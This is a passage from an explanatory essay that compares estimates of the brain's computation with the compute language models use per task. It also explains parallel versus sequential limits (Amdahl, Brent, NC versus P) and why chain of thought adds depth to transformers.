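| Deep network imitating a detailed simulation | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |

The last row comes from a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a very detailed simulation of one kind of cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep, but a far smaller one with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation.

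The difference came from how inputs interact in the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. If dendrites merely pass signals along to be added up, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed for firing, but the estimate is about a million times higher if each neuron does as much computation as a deep network. No other assumption changes the estimate nearly as much, and Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about it.

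He nevertheless leans towards the lower figures, partly because dendrites are shaped like trees. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one more complicated operation, which takes 10 FLOP, to the sum, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendrites instead each add 100 inputs and apply such an operation before the cell body combines the results, the neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Since a tree's branch points can't outnumber its tips, even the most elaborate tree would need only about 11 times as much computation as the plain sum. The argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares the computation within a single update. An estimate that counts computation only when spikes arrive could still grow a hundredfold or more if the dendrites need updating every millisecond.

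There are also reasons to distrust the high figure. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job, and they were predicting spikes and voltages more exactly than the brain may require. A system can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. As a test, the experimenters proposed teaching a single living neuron of this kind to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure.

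Simulating the brain below the level of the neuron would take much more computation. Published estimates for simulating its molecules range from about 4 × 10^29 to 10^43 FLOP/s. The dispute about copying described earlier is over whether any of that detail matters to thought. Carlsmith answers that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends out.

### Two estimates that don't count synapses

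The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, nervous tissue whose job engineers could already reproduce. The retina detects light and picks out edges and movement before sending signals down the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats it as handling ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10, or 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

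The last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, is the weak one. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by number of neurons instead of by size and got 10^13. The neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12. The choice between size and neuron count can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, even if the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Moravec also assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement. More recent network models that predict the retina's output from natural images take far more computation, though Carlsmith gives them little weight.

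The other method uses energy to set an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith cites a figure of 1.6 × 10^22 from Anders Sandberg. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the correct value, but the error hardly matters for a limit this high.

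Erasing a bit is not the same as performing a FLOP, and some physical process might erase few bits yet take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Real brains probably operate far below the ceiling. He mentions a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second, which is close to the estimate from counting synapses, though comparing bits with FLOP may not mean much.

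### Counting the operations of a working model

For a language model there is no need to guess what a neuron does. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are word fragments, and its parameters are the numbers that training has set. Each parameter that takes part in processing a token multiplies one number, and the model adds the result to a sum. That makes 2 FLOP. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, for any given token. The work of a task is then roughly

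2 × active parameters × tokens read and written.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is a convenient example because it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and Moonshot published its size. Newer models have overtaken it. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Reading a programming problem of 2,000 tokens and writing 8,000 tokens of reasoning and code would take 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. That work is a modest addition here, but it grows with the length of the text and can be as large as the rest of the computation when the text is very long.

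At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would do the same amount of arithmetic in about two-thirds of a second. A programmer might spend an hour on the problem. The table shows how many tokens Kimi K2 could process with the computation a brain would do in that hour, under each estimate of the brain's speed.

| Brain estimate | FLOP in one hour | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^16 | 560,000 |
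| 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^18 | 56 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^20 | 5.6 billion |

If the model can solve the problem in 10,000 tokens, it uses far less computation than even the lowest estimate for the brain. If it succeeds only once in ten attempts, the total should include all ten, but this total is still well below the lowest estimate. A long job that takes half a million tokens would use as much computation as the lowest estimate.

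The comparison is fair only for a task that the model can do to the required standard. During that hour the programmer's brain also sees, hears, maintains balance and remains able to do thousands of other things, so a small count for one task is not an estimate for general intelligence. But for a buyer who only wants the programming problem solved, the model's count is better evidence than any fact about synapses.

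### Comparing energy

Chirimuuta's 2-megawatt cluster uses about 100,000 times as much power as a 17-watt brain, but it may be serving thousands of people at once, so the ratio doesn't measure how much energy one artificial worker uses.

A single chip gives a better comparison. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 FLOP/s at the moderate precision that language models use, and draws up to 700 watts. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 is enough, but it needs about 35 times the brain's power. If it takes 10^17, a hundred chips are needed, which draw about 3,500 times the brain's power. If it takes 10^13, one hundredth of a chip's capacity is enough, and that share of its power is 7 watts, less than the brain uses.

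A machine can use less energy than a brain on the same task. A brain running at 20 watts uses 72,000 joules in an hour of thought. At full speed, the chip would use about 450 joules on the 10,000-token problem. Chips that write text usually run well below their peak, but even at a twentieth of peak speed the chip would use only about 9,000 joules, not counting cooling and other equipment. At that lower speed, a job of 100,000 tokens would take about 90,000 joules, more than the brain uses in the hour.

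### Why the best known method may not be the cheapest

A sound estimate from the brain gives an amount of computation that is enough, though less might do. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge took 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. Paul Christiano, one of his advisers, expected that the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible for some tasks, and that these tasks occupy most of the brain. If so, the estimate would be close to the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

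The minimum amount of computation a problem needs is hard to establish, even for problems far simpler than intelligence. The Fourier transform takes a series of measurements, such as samples of a sound, and works out how strongly each frequency is present. Computing it directly takes about n² operations for n samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant multipliers. For six decades nobody found a method whose operation count grew more slowly, and n log n came to look like the best possible.

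In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats the fast Fourier transform. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives its running time as n (log n)^(1−ε), with ε equal to 10^-13. If the constants were the same, it would save much less than one operation on a million samples. The same release contained a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that n log n was also "widely believed to be optimal" for multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

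On 24 November OpenAI went much further and proved how many operations the Fourier transform of n numbers takes in a standard theoretical model, the linear circuit. Each operation in such a circuit combines two available values into a weighted sum, with any constants as weights. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that every circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n) operations, and that some circuits exceed this growth rate by only an arbitrarily small power of log n. The proof checker Lean has verified both bounds.

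Earlier proofs that n log n was necessary were correct, but Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof covered only circuits whose constants are no larger than 1. The fast Fourier transform was the best method only under that restriction.

Experts can also guess too low. Many were confident that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes barely more than n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the number of steps grows like n^2.25.

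None of this makes a real computer much faster. Maier puts the largest possible saving for a million samples at a factor of four or five, before accounting for constants that nobody has worked out. Linear circuits also leave out the time spent fetching data from memory, which is most of the running time in real Fourier programs. But the Fourier transform has an exact one-line definition, and the minimum computation it needs still went unproved for 61 years. Nobody has defined general intelligence precisely enough to begin such a proof. A working program can show that some amount of computation is enough for a task, but there is no comparable support for the claim that less will never be enough.

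### Memory, training and the order of steps

A computer with enough FLOP/s for a job may still lack the memory to do it. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum essay on how fast AI could improve itself, puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes and a high-end AI chip's at about 100 gigabytes. One such chip can supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would take 100 of them to hold 10 terabytes and 1,000 to hold Moravec's 100. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, but all of them must be available in memory, and at a byte each they fill ten of those chips. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

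The estimates also assume that the right software already exists. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith knew of no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of FLOP/s was not the main reason.

Developers produce neural networks by training them, which takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and 10^19 to train. For language models, a common rule is that training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as much as running the model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to process 46 trillion tokens in use. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 95 years to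 do as much. Failed runs and smaller experiments add to that total. A company can spread the computation over millions of users, but someone who wants an ability that no existing model has must first do the training.

The total number of operations also doesn't determine a computation's depth, which is the number of operations that must be done one after another. A thousand chips can share 10^15 independent operations, but they can't speed up a chain of the same number in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

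## Finding the steps that must be done one after another

More processors shorten a computation only if some of its operations can run at the same time. A buyer can estimate the benefit roughly from the share of the computation that can be split among processors, or more exactly from the computation's work and depth.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that the part of a job nobody can divide limits what parallel machines gain. The formula now named after him assumes that a fraction s of the running time on one processor goes on steps that must happen in sequence, and that p processors can share the rest equally. If one processor takes an hour, p processors take s + (1 − s)/p hours, so the speed-up is

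1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

Suppose processors can share 95 per cent of the job, so s is 0.05. A hundred processors finish in 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 of an hour, a speed-up of about 17. As p grows, the shared part shrinks towards zero, but the 0.05 stays. So the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, and the job always takes at least three minutes.

| Processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
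| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 |

John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, replied in 1988. His group had run three scientific problems more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. He pointed out that people who get a larger machine usually run a larger job on it, which takes about as long as the old job did on the old machine.

Suppose a job takes an hour on 100 processors, with three minutes spent on sequential steps and 57 on work shared among all the processors. One processor would need 3 + 57 × 100 = 5,703 minutes, so the speed-up is about 95. Gustafson's general formula for the speed-up is s + (1 − s)p, where p is the number of processors and s is the sequential fraction of the time on the parallel machine. Amdahl's formula uses the sequential fraction of the time on one processor instead. Here that is three minutes out of 5,703, or about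 0.05 per cent, which also gives a speed-up of about 95. Gustafson's formula is more useful to a buyer who wants to run a bigger job in the same time, while Amdahl's is better for estimating how much sooner an existing job would finish.

Bigger jobs can also have longer chains of steps. A simulation of air flow divides space into cells and advances them all by one small time step after another. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many, and the time step usually also has to be halved to keep the simulation stable. Even with eight times as many processors, the run then takes twice as long, because it has twice as many time steps to do in order.

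### Dividing work by depth

Few real jobs consist of one part that nobody can divide and another that divides perfectly. The Australian mathematician Richard Brent published a more general bound in 1974. On p processors,

time ≤ work/p + depth.

The bound follows from sorting the operations into rounds. The first round contains every operation that needs no earlier result, and each later round contains the operations that become ready once the round before is complete. The number of rounds is the depth. If a round has w operations, p processors finish it in w/p steps, rounded up, which is less than w/p + 1. Adding this up over all the rounds gives a total of less than work/p + depth. No schedule can take less time than either work/p or the depth, so Brent's schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one.

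Suppose two computations each have 10^12 operations and run on 10^6 processors. Divided evenly, the work comes to 10^6 operations per processor. The first computation has a depth of 10^3, so it takes at most 1,001,000 steps and nearly all the processors stay busy. The second has a depth of 10^9, so it takes at least 10^9 steps, and on average 99.9 per cent of the processors are idle. The table gives the times at 10^9 steps a second.

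| Processors | Depth 10^3 | Depth 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 1 to 2 seconds |
| 10^6 | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 10^9 | 1 to 2 microseconds | 1 second |

The general test is to divide the work by the depth, which gives 10^9 for the shallow computation and 1,000 for the deep one. Adding processors speeds up a computation almost in proportion while their number is below this ratio, and hardly helps once it is far above. The test is optimistic because it assumes that moving data between processors takes no time.

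### Chains that only look unavoidable

Depth is a property of a method, and a better method for the same problem may be much shallower. People adding two 1,000-digit numbers by hand work through the columns one at a time, because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. But a column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does, whatever arrives from the right. A column whose digits add up to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.

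A machine can classify all thousand columns at once and then merge neighbours into blocks. A block of two behaves like its left column, unless that column adds up to 9, in which case it behaves like its right column. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covers all the columns in ten rounds, and about ten more rounds deliver the correct carry to each column. The addition then takes about twenty successive steps instead of a thousand.

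Theorists describe problems that have such shortcuts by comparing two classes, P and NC. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that P contains the problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time polynomial in log n, where n is the size of the input. When n is a million, log n is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² rounds needs about 400. Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can do all the processors' work in turn and still finish in polynomial time.

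A problem can have a fast parallel method even if nobody finds it for decades. One example is assigning n people to n jobs when each person can do only some of them. Trying every assignment means checking n! possibilities. Ordinary algorithms take polynomial time, but the textbook method improves the assignment step by step, and each step depends on the last. In the 1980s researchers found fast parallel methods that use random numbers and succeed with high probability. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof from June 2026 that the problem can be solved quickly in parallel without random numbers, which puts it in NC. For practical purposes, the random methods had already shown that the work doesn't have to be done in a long series of dependent steps.

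### The circuit value problem

An inherently serial problem is in P but, as far as anyone can tell, not in NC. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the final output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Here is a small circuit with inputs x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1.

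| Gate | What it computes | Value | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x AND y | 0 | 1 |
| B | y OR z | 1 | 1 |
| C | NOT A | 1 | 2 |
| D | B AND C | 1 | 3 |

The work is 4 and the depth is 3, so a second processor saves one step and a third saves no more. A circuit of a million gates could have a chain almost a million gates long. If each gate feeds only one other gate, known methods can evaluate even a long chain in a few dozen rounds, much as with the carries. But if gates can feed several others, nobody knows a method that always avoids going through the circuit more or less in order.

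Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation works because a computer's memory after each step depends in a simple, fixed way on its memory before that step. A layer of gates can compute one step, so a program that runs for t steps becomes a circuit with about t layers. A fast parallel method for evaluating all circuits would therefore speed up every polynomial-time program, and NC would equal P.

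Many less artificial problems are P-complete too. One is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules such as "if A and B, then C". The obvious method is to apply every rule that fits the known facts, add the new facts and repeat. The rules in one round can all be applied at once, but the number of rounds can grow with the length of the list.

### Cellular automata and irreducibility

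A system can have very simple rules and still have no known shortcut for working out its later states. In a one-dimensional cellular automaton, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and all the cells update at once, each based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except when all three cells are 1. Starting from a single 1, the rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern soon becomes intricate.

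*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning needs longer chains of computation as well as more processors. It uses Rule 110 as an example of an inherently serial problem, on the grounds that Rule 110 is universal. Universality alone doesn't establish this, because the original proof imitated other machines with an exponential slowdown, and a fast method of predicting such slow imitations would not speed up the original programs. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an imitation that is only polynomially slower, which showed that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

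Rule 90 looks just as simple, but it has a shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells that many places away was 1 at the start. A million steps is a sum of powers of two, so predicting the result takes at most 20 jumps.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than running it. He argues that irreducible processes are common in nature. Rule 90 is reducible, and Rule 110 appears not to be. Irreducibility concerns total computation, while P-completeness concerns time on parallel machines. Even an irreducible process may have plenty of work that processors can share. If a row of Rule 110 has a million cells, a million processors can update them together, but they have no known way to skip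 most of the rows.

### NC versus P is still open

No one has proved that NC differs from P, but most theorists believe it does, and Liu and colleagues explicitly assume it. If NC equals P, every problem in P has a fast parallel method, and none is inherently serial in the theoretical sense.

The question was still open in early December 2026, two months after OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on open problems on 6 October. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in the collection. The theoretical results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include none on NC versus P. One result proves that random choices don't let a computer solve more problems when its working memory grows only like log n. Those problems were already known to be in NC, so the proof doesn't apply to the ones that theorists suspect are serial. Another result concerns circuits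 with only three layers, whereas circuits for problems in NC can have many more.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining 0s and 1s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a particular sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table. That result is about work. For depth, Leslie Valiant and three colleagues proved in 1983 that any polynomial-size circuit for a problem in VP can be rebuilt with only about (log n)² layers. Theorists expect that this fails for ordinary circuits of 0s and 1s, where some problems with small circuits would have no shallow ones.

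OpenAI's paper on multiplying tables of numbers also sets a minimum size for any circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed this result after publication. The minimum grows like n times some power of log n, and it is the first for such a problem to grow faster than n. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends it to ordinary circuits. But checking a list is highly parallel, because a machine can compare every pair of items at once and then combine the answers in a few rounds.

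Proving that NC differs from P would require showing that some problem in P needs polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows faster than every power of log n. Before these results, the best lower bound on depth for any specific problem was only about 3 log n, or roughly 60 layers for a million inputs.

Theorists disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Aaronson now feels that one "is not far", while Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he won't live to see one. A proof would still leave NC versus P open. Beliefs about how hard problems are can also be wrong. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow the best methods for certain logic problems must be. He raised it to 96 after the proof about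 VP and VNP.

### What P-completeness leaves possible

Even if NC differs from P, a P-complete problem may still run much faster on parallel hardware. To be in NC, a problem must be solvable in time bounded by a power of log n, which is a greater speedup than most users need. A method that cut a million rounds to a thousand would not put the problem in NC, but at one second per round it would shorten the job from over eleven days to about sixteen minutes. Conversely, a method that uses n³ processors counts as efficient in theory but is impractical for large inputs, since it would need 10^18 processors when n is a million.

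P-completeness also concerns a problem in general, including its worst cases. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that perfectly bouncing billiard balls can carry out any computation, so predicting where colliding bodies will end up must sometimes be as hard as running a program. A planet orbiting a single star is much easier to predict. Its position a thousand years from now can be calculated from its current position and speed, without calculating the years in between. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank may depend on others.

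An approximate answer may need a much shorter chain of sequential steps than an exact one. Weather forecasters, for example, don't track each air molecule. Whether approximation helps depends on the question. The circuit value problem has a one-bit answer, so an approximation is of little use.

More hardware can also reduce the number of steps that must be done one after another, but the amount needed grows exponentially. Ten neighbouring cells of Rule 110, ten steps from now, depend on 30 cells today. A table of all 2^30 possible patterns of those 30 cells, about a billion, would let a machine jump ten steps at a time. Twenty steps from now, the same ten cells depend on 50 cells today, so jumping twenty steps would take a table of 2^50 entries, about a million times as many. The same happens when a Sudoku solver tries every combination of digits in several blanks at once, because each extra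 blank multiplies the number of combinations by up to nine.

Checking a long chain of steps can be far quicker than producing it. If someone supplies a value for every gate in a circuit, a million processors can check a million gates at the same time, because checking a gate requires only its own inputs and output. A machine can exploit this by guessing intermediate results and testing them all at once, though the time this saves depends on how often the guesses are right.

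### The hundred-step constraint

Nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses, but the speed of neurons limits how many steps it can do one after another in a given time. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard observed that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise something and react in about half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that allows about 100 steps in sequence. Artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. The brain therefore has to recognise things in relatively few successive steps, with many neurons working in parallel.

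The real chain is probably shorter, because half a second also includes the time it takes to move a hand. Simon Thorpe and colleagues reported in 1996 showing people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asking whether each contained an animal. Scalp recordings differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, which is enough time for about 30 steps.

Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives the brain 5 × 10^14 operations in half a second, or 5 trillion for each of 100 steps. But each neuron's step takes several rounds of operations, one after another. Adding up 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds, and if each neuron does as much as the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate one, the 100 steps could take around 10,000 rounds in total. That is still enough work in each round to occupy 50 billion processors. At a billion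 rounds a second, the chain itself would take ten microseconds.

The constraint applies to using a skill, not to acquiring it. A goalkeeper can judge a penalty kick in a hundred steps because years of practice have already adjusted the synapses. That practice was itself a long sequential computation, in which each attempt built on the ones before.

It also sets no comparably tight limit on long deliberation. At five milliseconds a step, an hour of thought allows a chain of at most 720,000 steps, and a working year of 2,000 hours allows at most about 1.4 billion. The thinker may need far fewer. Someone looking for a mathematical proof may spend most of a year on approaches that fail, and different people could have tried many of those at the same time. But a failed approach often suggests the next one, and those attempts have to be made in order. The length of the finished proof doesn't show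 how many attempts depended on earlier ones. The P-completeness of reasoning with if-then rules doesn't show this either, because it doesn't establish how often people meet the hard cases.

The upper limit is still useful for judging hardware. Anything a person works out in an hour takes at most 720,000 neural steps in sequence. If each step takes up to 100 rounds, in line with the figure of 10,000 rounds for half a second, the chain is at most 72 million rounds long, and a machine that completed a billion rounds a second would finish it in less than a tenth of a second. This estimate assumes enough processors, no delay in moving data between them, and a program that follows the brain's own method. A machine that works differently could need a much longer or shorter chain, so the chain's length has to be worked out from that machine's design.

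## How much step-by-step work neural networks can do

A neural network calculates in layers. It can do all the calculations within a layer at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the one before. The longest chain of steps therefore depends on how many layers the network has and how often its output goes back in as input. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that keeps this chain short so that parallel chips can train the model quickly.

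### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Until 2017 the standard networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, and at each token it updates its memory, a list of numbers, using the old memory and the token. In general nobody knows how to compute the memory after the thousandth token without first computing it after the 999th, so extra chips do little to speed up reading a single text.

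A transformer has no such memory. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every position in the text and updates all the lists together. In the attention step, the network scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes each position separately. No position's result depends on another position's result from the same layer.

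The advantage is greatest in training, when the whole text already exists and the network is trained to predict every token from the ones before it. Liu and colleagues compare 96-layer models on a training text of 32,768 tokens. A transformer needs 96 sequential steps, one per layer. They count 96 steps per token for a recurrent network, or about three million in total. That count is too high for the usual design, because the first layer can start on the next token while the second layer is still handling the current one. The recurrent network then needs about 32,900 sequential steps, more than 340 times as many as the transformer.

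State-space models, such as Mamba, are an attempt to combine the two designs. They carry a memory from token to token but update it by a linear rule, so a machine can merge many updates into one. This makes them quick to train, but it also means a longer text adds hardly any depth to their computation.

### What fits into one pass

Theorists use a class of circuits called TC0 to describe what a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute. These circuits contain threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of this kind can solve it with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input and a depth that stays constant.

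Such circuits are good at counting. To tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a circuit can use one layer of gates to test for "at least one 1", "at least two 1s" and so on, and a few more gates to check whether the total is odd. Without threshold gates, no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do this.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that anything a transformer computes in a single pass is in TC0. They assume that the numbers the network holds at each position take up at most c log n bits, for some constant c. So few bits have only n^c possible settings, so a circuit can compute any function of them by lookup, with one gate to recognise each setting. The lookup takes three layers of gates. The circuit then imitates one layer of the transformer as follows:

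1. It looks up the relevance score for every pair of positions at once, in 3 layers of gates.
2. It adds up the scores for each position. Threshold circuits can add n short numbers in some constant number of layers, D.
3. It turns the scores into weights and applies them, in 3 more layers.
4. It adds up the weighted information, in another D layers.
5. It looks up the result of the small network at each position, in 3 layers.

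That makes 9 + 2D layers of gates for each transformer layer, plus 3 at the start to encode the input. A 96-layer transformer therefore becomes a circuit of depth 867 + 192D. The circuit needs more gates for a longer text, but its depth stays the same.

All of TC0 lies within NC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods. If TC0 is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, then no transformer can solve a P-complete problem in one pass for inputs of every length, however well its developers train it. P-complete problems include evaluating circuits and drawing conclusions from if-then rules. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list whether TC0 equals P as an open question as of August 2026.

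They also report that the limit is essentially tight, because sufficiently wide transformers can solve every problem in TC0. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16, rather than using more bits for longer texts. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, a single pass can do no more than constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. Such a network can't tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

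Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism trade-off. State-space models fit the pattern, since they train about as fast as transformers and the main versions are also limited to TC0 in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, without evidence, that the limit might help networks learn by ruling out some complicated solutions.

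### Tracing a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under cup 1 of five, and someone swaps pairs of cups six times. A model that writes down where the ball is after each swap produces the right-hand column of this table.

| Swap | Ball is under cup |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 |

Each entry depends only on the entry above it and the next swap, so even a very shallow network can produce it. A model that has to answer immediately must compute "5" from the list of swaps in a single pass.

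Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a network can merge neighbouring swaps, then merge the results, until one rearrangement remains. Six swaps take three rounds of merging and a million take 20, so the cup problem is not inherently serial. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed. Theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can solve the problem at every length.

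Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of this problem with arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write out the arrangement after every step. To check whether the written steps helped only by providing more information to learn from, the researchers trained further models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. Only the models that read their steps back did well. The others mostly scored around 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

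Repeated squaring gave a similar result. The task is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime each time. A transformer with a single layer could do this perfectly if it wrote out the steps. Shallow models could add moderately long sequences of numbers modulo 7, a problem in TC0, without reading anything back.

The researchers scored the step-writing models by showing them the correct steps so far and checking whether they predicted every next step. This doesn't inflate the scores, because a model that predicts every step correctly this way would also produce the whole chain correctly on its own.

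### How chain of thought adds depth

When a language model writes, it adds each new token to the text and runs the whole network again, so each pass can build on the previous result. A 96-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens can run through more than three million layers in sequence. If one layer counts as one neural step, the model would have to write 7,500 tokens to match the 720,000 neural steps that fit into an hour of human thought.

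Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit of T gates. For the small circuit of gates A to D in the previous section, the model writes 0, 1, 1, 1, one value per gate. In each pass, attention fetches the values that the next gate needs, and the small network applies the gate. The number of layers stays the same however deep the circuit is.

This is an extremely wasteful way to evaluate circuits, since Kimi K2 would perform about 6.4 × 10^10 operations to compute a single AND gate. The proof shows what is possible, and a model that reasons well will get more done with each token.

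*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) instead shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. The model has no tape, but its own text records every move the machine makes. To find the symbol the machine is scanning, the model adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. How much a model can do then depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with input length.

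| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

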